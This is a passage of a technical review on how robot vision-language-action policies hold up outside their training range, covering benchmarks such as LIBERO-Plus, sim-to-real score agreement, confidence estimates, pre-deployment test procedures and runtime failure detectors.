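The paper calls its changes modest, but that seems wrong for the camera, which some tests moved to twice its original distance from the scene or tens of degrees around the table. Changes in wallpaper and camera position have no common scale, so the order of the rows depends partly on how much the researchers changed each factor.

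The layout row also combines two changes that affected five of the ten models, including π₀ and UniVLA, very differently. Adding unfamiliar objects lowered their success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. A designer who tested only with added objects would have wrongly concluded that those models found their targets reliably.

Ordinary test scores can even rank models in the wrong order for robustness. Kim and colleagues trained a policy to predict a description of the task's next moments, then compared it on *LIBERO-Plus* with a baseline that had the same design and the same varied pretraining data. The two scored about the same on ordinary LIBERO, at 81.6% and 82.0%. Under changes in camera, lighting, background and noise, the new method averaged 69.1% and the baseline 38.2%. A single-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT had the highest ordinary score, 95.3%, but averaged 57.7%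 in the altered scenes.

### Scores from 2026

Newer models lose less of their score when test conditions change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives comparison figures for π₀.₅, which scored 96.9% on ordinary LIBERO and 84.6% on *LIBERO-Plus*. New lighting lowered its score by about one percentage point and new backgrounds by about two. It still did worst when the camera changed (72.0%) or the starting pose changed (76.6%).

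The same table shows that a model can do well on several tests and still have a serious weakness. The model that Tsagkas and colleagues built scored 88.6% in unchanged scenes and lost less than two points to changes in lighting, backgrounds or image noise, while π₀.₅ lost ten points to image noise. With the camera in a new position, its success rate fell to 9.8%. The model marks the target on a grid laid over the image and learns which movement goes with each grid position, but those pairings hold only for the training camera. Nakura and colleagues found the same problem in policies that label image patches by row and column.

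*LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) is a harsher test of seven recent models. Its 22 changes include delayed commands and errors in the arm's position readings, each at three strengths. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in unchanged scenes and from 40% to 63% under the changes. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% in unchanged scenes, but 57% and 50% under the changes. CogACT scored a point lower than AVA-VLA in unchanged scenes but almost nine points higher under the changes.

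The strength of a change matters as much as its kind. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its normal success under the mildest motion blur, 29% under medium blur and 2% under strong blur, so a test with only mild blur would have missed the collapse. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. If blur had caused all of that loss, stronger blur should have lowered success further, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

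Two benchmarks can also give the same model different scores for the same factor. With altered brightness or shadows, π₀.₅ kept 77% of its normal success rate in *LIBERO-MOR*, or about 74% of attempts. Its lighting score on *LIBERO-Plus* was 96.1%. The two benchmarks changed the lighting in different ways, and each score covers only the changes its researchers chose.

Even scores on a single benchmark vary between research groups. On *LIBERO-Plus*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, measured 53.5% for π₀.₅, against the 84.6% above, and 34% for OpenVLA-OFT, against the 69.6% in the original paper. On LIBERO-PRO, they measured 67% and 50% for the same two models. They averaged over kinds of change and may have used different versions of the models, but the gaps on *LIBERO-Plus* are large enough that comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers.

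### The same simulator on both sides

Jin and colleagues tested their policies outside the training range in the same simulator that had produced the training data, then tested them on the real robot. The table shows the percentage success rates of two policies trained with all five factors randomised. One learned only by copying demonstrations, while the other also practised by trial and error.

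| Task | Copying: simulated | Copying: real | With practice: simulated | With practice: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 54 | 49.7 | 60 | 50.8 |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 44 | 41.0 | 87 | 51.4 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 49 | 11.5 | 72 | 16.2 |
| Stack two bowls | 65 | 63.1 | 68 | 64.6 |
| Pick up two bottles | 52 | 23.8 | 67 | 30.8 |
| Average | 52.8 | 37.8 | 70.8 | 42.8 |

For the policy that copied demonstrations, simulated scores nearly matched real ones on the bowls and the cup, but the simulated score on the hammer was four times the real one. No single correction would turn simulated scores into real ones, because the error depends on the task.

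The simulated tests used textures, lamps and cameras outside the training range, but everything else matched training, including the renderer, the simulated motors and the simulated contact between gripper and object. The hammer task probably suffers most because the robot has to hold a tool firmly and land it on a small target, but Jin and colleagues did not isolate the cause. When they distorted gravity, friction and bounciness in training, real-world success fell, though by less than when they degraded the rendering.

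The simulated test ranked training methods much better than it predicted their success. Jin and colleagues compared ten choices of which factors to randomise, from none to all five. The average simulated scores put the ten in the same order as the scores on the real robot, so a designer could have picked the best one from simulation alone. But each simulated average was 11 to 15 points too high.

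Simulated scores ranked policies less reliably when the policies were trained in different ways. A policy trained by trial and error in unvaried scenes averaged 53.4% in simulation, slightly above the 52.8% of a policy trained to copy fully randomised demonstrations. On the real robot, the trial-and-error policy scored lower, at 33.4% against 37.8%. Adding randomisation to trial-and-error training raised the simulated average by 17 points, nearly twice the gain on the real robot. Trial and error rewards whatever works in the simulator, including movements that exploit its errors, so it is likely to inflate simulated scores more than copying does. That explanation is untested here, and the trial-and-error policies also used a different output format, which could have affected the comparison.

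### Right results for the wrong reasons

Several models in the *LIBERO-Plus* study lost only about ten points under new lighting. To find out why, the researchers fed the models black images. When every camera was blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so the models depended on sight. When only the main camera was blacked out, leaving the robot's wrist camera, three of the models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera sits close to the object, and its view changes little when a lamp moves.

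OpenVLA-OFT scored 85.8% under new lighting in the version with both cameras and 68.2% in the version without a wrist camera. The two versions' scores on new backgrounds were within a tenth of a point of each other. The lighting result therefore reflects where the cameras are more than what the model learned to ignore, and it would not carry over to a robot with one camera on a stand.

The camera tests moved only the main camera, so a model with a second camera still had one undisturbed view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% under camera changes with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The tests did not measure what would happen if the wrist camera were knocked out of place.

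A model can score well on reworded instructions because it ignores them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven changes tested, which could be mistaken for good language understanding. But when the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success dropped nearly to zero. Told to pick up the butter, the model picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

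Each of those training scenes was paired with only one task, so the model could infer the task from the scene alone. This is the same kind of shortcut as running right in CoinRun. Rewording the instruction can't expose the shortcut, because the task stays the same and the model can still infer it from the scene. A test that exposes it has to give instructions for two different tasks in the same scene.

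The models do not ignore language altogether. In *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its normal success when the instruction contained typing errors or vague wording, but only 0.5% when one irrelevant clause was added to an otherwise intact instruction. Five of the other six models kept between 60% and 73% under the same change. With a blank instruction, the model has only the scene to go on, whereas an extra clause may push it towards some other behaviour. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

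Models can also learn a shortcut that links an object to a movement. Tsagkas and colleagues trained three models to control a real robot arm, using 16 demonstrations of each task, such as rotating a carrot or moving a banana back. All three scored between 94% and 96% on the tasks they had learned. When the researchers swapped the movements between objects, for example by asking for the banana to be rotated, π₀.₅ scored 38% and OTTER 31%. Both usually went to the right object but made the movement they had learned for it. The third model, which processes the object's location and the skill separately, scored 92%, a difference that testing only the learned tasks would have missed.

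### One change at a time

Real rooms rarely change in only one respect. *LIBERO-Plus* measured how OpenVLA-OFT coped with six kinds of change alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. The natural benchmark for a pair is independence. If s₀ is the success rate in unchanged scenes, and s_A and s_B the rates under each change alone, independence predicts

$$s_{AB}=\frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

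so that each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. The paper's own measure is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials. It is negative exactly when the success rate for the pair is below this prediction.

The table applies the formula to six of the pairs, with s₀ = 97.1%.

| Pair of changes | Harder change alone | Predicted by independence | Measured |
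|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Background and camera | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Lighting and camera | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Layout and noise | 71.5 | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Noise and starting pose | 39.1 | 28.8 | 22.2 |
| Camera and starting pose | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

The model scored lower on every pair of changes than it would have if their effects were independent, and in 12 of the 15 pairs the shortfall was too large to be explained by chance. A new background lowered the model's score by 11 points on its own and by almost 20 when added to a moved camera.

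An earlier study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion. In simulation, it compared each of 21 pairs of factors with the harder of the two factors alone. The difference was within 6% for 16 pairs. Two pairs, both involving distractors, were easier than the harder factor alone.

The two papers use different measures, but that does not explain their disagreement. The 15 pairs of factors in *LIBERO-Plus* score between 18% and 51% below the harder factor alone by Xie and colleagues' measure, so none would count as harmless.

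The more likely explanation is the training data. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in 5 to 100 environments, each with its own lighting, textures, distractors and camera position. With 100 environments, no single factor lowered the score by more than 10 points, so there were only small losses to compound. The LIBERO demonstrations hardly varied. The tests also differed. In the main simulated experiments of 2023, the camera moved at most 2.5 cm in each direction.

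One mechanism that neither study tested could explain both results. Each unfamiliar change may throw off the model's estimate of where the object is. A policy from narrow training may tolerate a small error from the lamp or the camera alone, but miss when the two add up. A policy from varied training would make almost no error under the easier change, so its success would depend mainly on the harder one.

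The real-robot evidence that some pairs of changes do no extra harm together is also weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues tested a robot trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations. It picked up objects in 91.7% of trials under familiar conditions, 52.8% with a new table texture, and 50.0% with a new texture and new distractors. If the two changes acted independently, the expected rate for the pair would be 46%. A few dozen trials per condition are too few to distinguish 46% from 53%, the rate with the new texture alone.

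Most robustness tests still change one thing at a time. A model that keeps 90% of its success under each of six changes would keep only 53% under all six together if their effects were independent, and less if they compounded. *LIBERO-MOR* and the real-world trials of Jin and colleagues test only single changes. Jin and colleagues cite the 2023 finding as a basis for their design, but it is most likely to hold for their policy trained on all five factors. For the policies trained on one factor or none, the real-world scores probably overstate how well they would do in a room where the lamp, the tablecloth and the clutter all change.

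### What more varied data repaired

*LIBERO-Plus* also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. The table compares its success rates before and after retraining, in per cent.

| Change at test time | Before | After | Varied in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | yes |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | yes |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | extra objects only |
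| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | no |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | yes |
| All changes | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

The camera score rose by 37 points, while the starting-pose score rose by fewer than 9 and remained by far the lowest. The scores differ because of how the team made the data, which was by replaying movements from existing demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. The camera, lamp and wallpaper can change freely in a replay because the arm's movements stay correct. The team left out new starting poses and moved targets because they require new movements, which it could not generate reliably.

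The 92.8% score needs the same caution as the original LIBERO scores. The cameras in the new training data differed from the test cameras by only 5°, so the camera test is close to an in-range test for this model. The result shows that varied data can repair a known weakness, but not how the model would perform with a camera placed well outside both sets of positions.

### Does the model's certainty fall?

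A narrow range would do less harm if a policy became less certain in unfamiliar scenes, because the robot could then stop or ask for help. The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested showed no outward sign of uncertainty, and reached for a missing bottle much as they reached for one that was there.

Some policies choose each movement from a list of options and assign each option a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines these probabilities into an estimate of success. It found that the estimates were systematically too high for some dimensions of movement and too low for others, and that averaging across several wordings of the instruction made them more accurate. Models such as π₀.₅ produce continuous movements and have no such probabilities.

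Huang and colleagues therefore measure how familiar a situation is. They attach a small network to the policy's internal features and train it on successful demonstrations to predict random labels, each a list of +1s and −1s. No pattern connects the labels to the scenes. For a situation that occurs n times in training, the best the network can do is output the average of its n labels, and the average squared size of that output is

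$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert q\rVert^2\Big]=\frac{1}{n}$$

where d is the length of the list. Familiar situations therefore give small outputs and rare ones large outputs. A second step turns the output into a probability of success, using a set of labelled successes and failures.

On ordinary LIBERO, the estimates for π₀.₅ ranked a successful attempt as more promising than a failed one 88% of the time. *Calibration error* was also misleading in this comparison. It measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success, averaged over groups of attempts with similar confidence. Assigning every attempt the average success rate as its confidence gave the lowest calibration error of all, 0.017 against 0.062, although this can't identify which attempts will fail.

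In one application on ordinary LIBERO tasks, π₀.₅ briefly handed control to an expert policy when the estimate was low. The expert helped in 10% of attempts, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. When a similar share of attempts was chosen at random for help, success rose only to 89.7%.

The results on altered scenes are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues refitted the second step on labelled attempts from each altered benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* and LIBERO-PRO, before testing on it. For OpenVLA-OFT, the estimates were much more accurate than those from the 2025 method. On *LIBERO-Plus*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome was 0.03, against 0.18 for the 2025 method. The familiarity score can evidently separate successes from failures in altered scenes once somebody has collected examples there. Whether certainty falls enough without those examples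 has not been measured.

Refitting did not remove every confident error. Under lighting changes and some changes to the instruction, π₀.₅ usually succeeded, but the confidence estimates scored badly on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Huang and colleagues suspect that a few failures with high stated confidence caused the poor scores.

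## How can one check before deployment that the range was wide enough?

If a robot completes 300 in-range trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of in-range scenes. A robot with failure rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, which drops to 5% at p = 0.0099. The *rule of three* approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

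In use, a share q of the scenes lies outside the training range, and the overall failure rate is

$$p=(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}+q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

If 5% of deployment scenes fall outside the range (q), the robot fails on 80% of those scenes, and its failure rate on in-range scenes (p_in) is at its 1% upper bound, the overall failure rate is 4.95%. The 1% bound is correct, but it covers only in-range scenes. Ten times as many in-range trials would cut that bound to 0.1%, but the out-of-range scenes would still add 4 percentage points to the overall rate.

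In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack cubes using 150 real demonstrations. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials in the familiar scene, which puts its failure rate there below about 14%, but it failed 19 of 20 with a patterned cloth on the table. A policy trained in randomised simulation succeeded in all 20 trials in each scene.

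Trials drawn from the deployment distribution are far more informative than trials inside the training range. A robot with a 4% failure rate in use has less than a 5% chance of getting through 75 such trials without a failure. This holds only if the trials are independent. If all 75 take place on one afternoon, they share the same sunlight and tablecloth, and give little evidence about other days.

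A designer can estimate q, the fraction of the time that conditions fall outside the training ranges, without running the robot. To do this, the designer photographs the workplace at random times and compares each photograph with the ranges. If none of 60 photographs shows a value outside them, q is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, q is below about 1% with the same confidence.

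### A test procedure

Before any trials, the designer needs to list everything that can change in use and the training range for each. Here is part of such a list for an imaginary robot that clears cups in a café.

| Factor | Range in training | Expected in use | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp brightness | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 0.4 to 2 times normal | 0.5, 0.3, 1.5, 2 and 3 times |
| Camera position | within 1 cm | up to 5 cm off after a knock | 2, 5 and 10 cm off |
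| Table surface | 500 textures | any cloth the café buys | 20 new cloths |
| Sunlight on the table | fixed (none) | most mornings | thin stripe, half the table, moving patch |
| Second cup | fixed (none) | often | other colour, same colour, touching |

One check is to list the factors that could vary in deployment and compare their expected ranges with those used in training. People who work at the site can supply some of the factors. Others come from the simulator's settings, where every constant is a fixed factor. Effects that the renderer can't produce, such as lens flare, belong on the list too. Writing the list takes very little effort and reveals fixed factors and ranges that are too narrow. It can't show how the model reacts to any of them, and it omits whatever nobody thought of.

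The next step is to test one factor at a time, starting at the edge of its training range and moving outwards. Measuring in physical units such as centimetres lets the designer compare the point of failure with the conditions expected in the café. The severity levels in *LIBERO-Plus* don't allow this comparison, because they depend on how many of four models solved a task. Testing past the expected value shows how much margin there is. The designer can rank cloths roughly by how far their features in the model are from those of the training textures. With 20 trials per step, the designer will notice a collapse in the success rate but can easily miss a drop from 90% to 80%.

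Single-factor tests miss failures that occur only when several things change together. Eight factors make 28 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times would take 560 trials. It is usually better to draw all the factors at random from the values expected in use and run a few hundred trials. Each trial then varies every pair at once, and together the trials give a failure rate for that distribution. To find which factor caused a failure, the designer has to replay the failed scene, returning one factor at a time to normal.

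Finally, the check needs a set of changes that nobody used for tuning. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each in the same 50 scenes. The best version will score about 80% by chance, so if the team picks it and reports that score, the figure will be about 10 points too high. Scores also become inflated, though more slowly, when a team keeps adjusting its training ranges until the policy passes.

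*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) proposes drawing complete physical scenes and tasks from a specified distribution at evaluation time. Nobody can then tune to particular scenes, though a team can still tune to the distribution. Somebody who didn't choose the training ranges should therefore pick the held-out changes and include kinds that are not on the list. Once the team has used the failures to improve the policy, it needs a new held-out set.

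### A small test on real images

Retraining and retesting a policy for every possible range takes too much robot time. Garcia and colleagues instead used a substitute task that needs no movement, in which a network locates three coloured cubes relative to the gripper from the pictures of two cameras. They collected 250 real scenes with known cube positions. For each candidate range, they trained a network on simulated images and measured its error on the stored photographs.

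They tuned one factor after another in this way, then used the chosen ranges for seven manipulation tasks, including pushing a cube, sweeping up foam pieces and straightening a rope. To check the substitute, they trained policies with four sets of randomised factors and ran 20 real trials per task.

| Randomised in training | Cube error (cm) | Real success, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image edits only | 6.92 | 0% |
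| Textures added | 2.52 | 56% |
| Lighting and object colours added | 1.62 | 70% |
| Camera added | 0.95 | 89% |

The two columns put the four settings in the same order. The paper gives 93% for the last row, but its seven task scores average 89%. The columns match less closely in the middle rows than they appear to, because the policies in those rows were trained with image edits and the cube networks were not. There are also only four settings, and each adds factors to the one before, so almost any sensible measure would rank them this way. The test has not been used to compare two different factors, such as lighting and camera position, and then checked against robot trials.

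The search also found ranges that were too wide. A large shift in object colour made the network confuse one cube with another, and too much camera variation raised the error. But the photographs determine what counts as too wide. If the camera hardly moves in them, nothing in the search favours a range that would cover a large knock to the camera. With the chosen ranges, the stacking policy succeeded in at least 16 of 20 real trials under a new cloth, two kinds of lighting and new cube colours, but in only 11 when the camera moved.

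A test that only measures how well the system locates objects can't detect problems with movement. In one failed trial, a cube turned by 90 degrees while the robot was pushing it, which had never happened in training, and the gripper kept moving without the cube. In another, a nut rotated in the gripper because the simulator's friction model was too simple.

### Agreement between simulated and real scores

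Most of the tests in the procedure are easier to run in simulation, so the designer needs to know how far to trust the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured this for robots that navigate around obstacles. They scanned a real room in three arrangements, copied each into a simulator, and ran nine navigation models in both, for a total of 810 runs. The real half took 40.5 hours and the simulated half took less than a minute.

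Their measure, the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between each model's simulated score xᵢ and its real score yᵢ:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped on contact. Models had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts.

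Turning off sliding, with no simulated motor noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. This is probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models and room that they used to calculate the correlation.

A high correlation does not make the simulated scores accurate. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time on the robot and 60%, 80% and 100% in simulation, r is exactly 1. Recent papers therefore add other measures. The *mean maximum rank violation* looks at pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order and counts the real difference between them:

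$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

This is zero in the example as well. Only the *mean bias error*, the average of xᵢ − yᵢ, shows the 30-point gap. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in simulation, uses all of these measures.

The same pattern occurs in practice. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a real workspace in simulation. The correlation between its simulated and real success rates was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, with no rank violations, yet nearly all the simulated rates were 7 to 14 points too low. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has the opposite bias. The line fitted to its results predicts about 24% success in simulation for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality. When each score was divided by the score in unchanged scenes, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average, so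 the simulator was a fair guide to how much each change lowered performance. That check covered one policy and five tasks.

Correlations from a handful of policies are also unreliable. *DREAM* compared three. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would reach r = 0.98 by chance about once in 16 times, so one such result on a single task would be weak evidence, though two would be stronger. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality with three policies on a single task. *H2RBench* (2026) avoids the problem by pooling four methods on four tasks into 16 pairs of scores. But if some tasks are easy both in simulation and on the robot, pooling can give a high r even when the simulator ranks the methods badly within each task.

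### Agreement on visual changes

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested the agreement between simulated and real results separately for each kind of change. It compared five vision-language-action models on nine tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot. One of the simulators was *REALM* (2025), whose developers had already checked it in nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real trials. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success.

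| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | *REALM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (blur, contrast, lighting) | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Layout of the scene | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Unseen objects | 0.81 | not tested | 0.88 |

With five policies, r has to exceed about 0.88 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the values for changes in appearance comes close. The real success rates are also rough, because each policy had five trials per task under each kind of change. Under changes in appearance, the policy that did best on the real robot ranked fourth out of five in VLA-Arena.

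The simulators also gave different results for which changes do the most harm. The study scaled each policy's losses so that 0 marks the least damaging kind of change and 1 the most damaging. On the real robot, appearance changes averaged 0.01 and unseen objects averaged 1.00. In SIMPLER, appearance changes scored 0.54. A designer who relied on SIMPLER might have worked on widening the lighting range when the policies' main weakness was new objects.

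Light extra training in *REALM*'s scenes improved the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, but too much made the policies fit fixed movements and hid how well they generalise. Matching the test scenes to reality also matters. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.48 between real results and a general simulated benchmark, and 0.90 when the simulation copied the real test conditions.

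These figures probably overstate how well a simulator predicts the real performance of a policy trained by domain randomisation. Many recent evaluation projects test policies that learned mainly from real recordings. *RoboLab* (2026) does this deliberately, so that a policy can't fit the simulator's quirks. A policy trained by domain randomisation could have learned those quirks, as Kadian's navigation models did with the walls. Testing it in a second simulator, with a different renderer and physics engine, would expose some of them, although both simulators may lack the same real-world effects.

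A simulator that predicts how often a policy succeeds may not predict how often it is unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran three policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 trials per setting in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule. The kind of accident did carry over, as when one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot. Simulation can therefore help a designer find dangerous behaviour, but the simulated accident rate is not a good estimate of the real one.

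### Estimating the effect of too few scenes

A designer can measure one kind of narrowness without real data. A policy trained on a limited sample of scenes performs better on that sample than on new scenes from the same ranges. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, call this the *simulation optimisation bias* and use an estimate of it to decide when to stop training. Their method, SPOTA, was developed for randomised physics.

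A small example shows the bias. Suppose each scene has one property ξ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the policy picks a single number θ and pays (θ − ξ)². After training on n scenes, the best θ is their average. Its expected cost is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\ \text{on the training scenes},\qquad 1+\frac{1}{n}\ \text{on new scenes}$$

With 10 scenes, the policy's loss appears to be 0.9 but is actually 1.1. The best possible policy, θ = 0, has a loss of 1, so this one is 0.1 worse.

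The best possible policy is usually unknown, so SPOTA trains reference policies on further samples of scenes and measures how much better they do there than the candidate policy. It uses several such comparisons to calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's shortfall. If the limit is too high, training continues with more scenes. In experiments on two nonlinear control systems, Muratore's team found that policies trained this way could transfer directly to the real systems.

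The estimate can show that a policy was trained on too few scenes, but not that the range was too narrow, because the reference scenes come from the same simulator as the training scenes. If the real scene has ξ = 3, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 100 lowers the policy's cost there only from 9.1 to 9.01. The estimated shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.01, so the policy passes the check. A factor that the simulator never varies has no effect on the estimate.

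### Detecting trouble in use

Testing will miss some factors, so many researchers add a monitor that can stop the robot or call for help. One kind flags scenes unlike the training data, as the familiarity score of Huang and colleagues does, and the other predicts failure. The two can give different results, because a well-randomised policy may easily handle a tablecloth it has never seen and still drop a familiar cup.

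Failure detectors usually give every time step t of an attempt a risk score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a line δ_t. The line has to vary with time, because scores rise and fall even in successful attempts. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets it with *conformal prediction*, using successful attempts on familiar tasks that it kept out of the detector's training. In the version that Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, describe, the line is

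$$\delta_t=\mu_t+q_\alpha$$

where μ_t is the typical score at step t and the margin q_α is large enough that only a chosen share α of successful attempts would cross the line. If α is 10%, at most about one successful attempt in ten should set off a false alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states that the bound on the false-alarm rate holds for successful attempts from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new lamp can raise the scores of successful attempts, and the false-alarm rate can then take any value. The bound also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector calibrated on in-range scenes therefore has the same weakness as a policy trained on them.

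Rajaprakash and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles domain randomisation. They added attempts with distractors, clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the data for training and calibrating SAFE, an existing failure detector. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine values of α. An F1 score is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

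| Detector | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with altered attempts | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The altered attempts helped in every column. But for π₀ on the real robot, both detectors scored lower than an alarm that always goes off. Such an alarm has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of attempts fails, so its score of 0.73 means that about 58% of the attempts failed. F1 doesn't count successful attempts that are correctly left alone, so it overstates how good the constant alarm is. Even so, a score of 0.54 is too low for a safety monitor.

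Detectors also do worse on changes they have not seen. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure. In the failed attempts, it ranked such a step above an ordinary one 97% of the time. When they shifted the image sideways instead, without retraining the classifier, it did so 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Even the 97% is optimistic, because the classifier was trained and tested on attempts with the same tasks and starting positions.

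The classifier also raised about 3.3 warnings per attempt in unaltered scenes. OpenVLA fails in 43% of attempts in those scenes, so some of the warnings may have been justified, but a person interrupted several times per attempt will soon ignore them. Checking every step naturally leads to frequent alarms. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of attempts would contain at least one. Conformal methods avoid this by limiting false alarms per attempt.

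When failures are rare, most of a failure detector's alarms can be false. If a robot fails in 5% of attempts, and its detector catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of successes, the detector will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 attempts. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms, but the stricter threshold would also miss more failures or catch them later.

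An alarm may come too late to prevent an accident, so the recording of a flagged attempt is often more useful than the alarm itself. If many of the flagged attempts happened in morning sunlight, the designer can add that lighting to the simulator and to the next round of tests.
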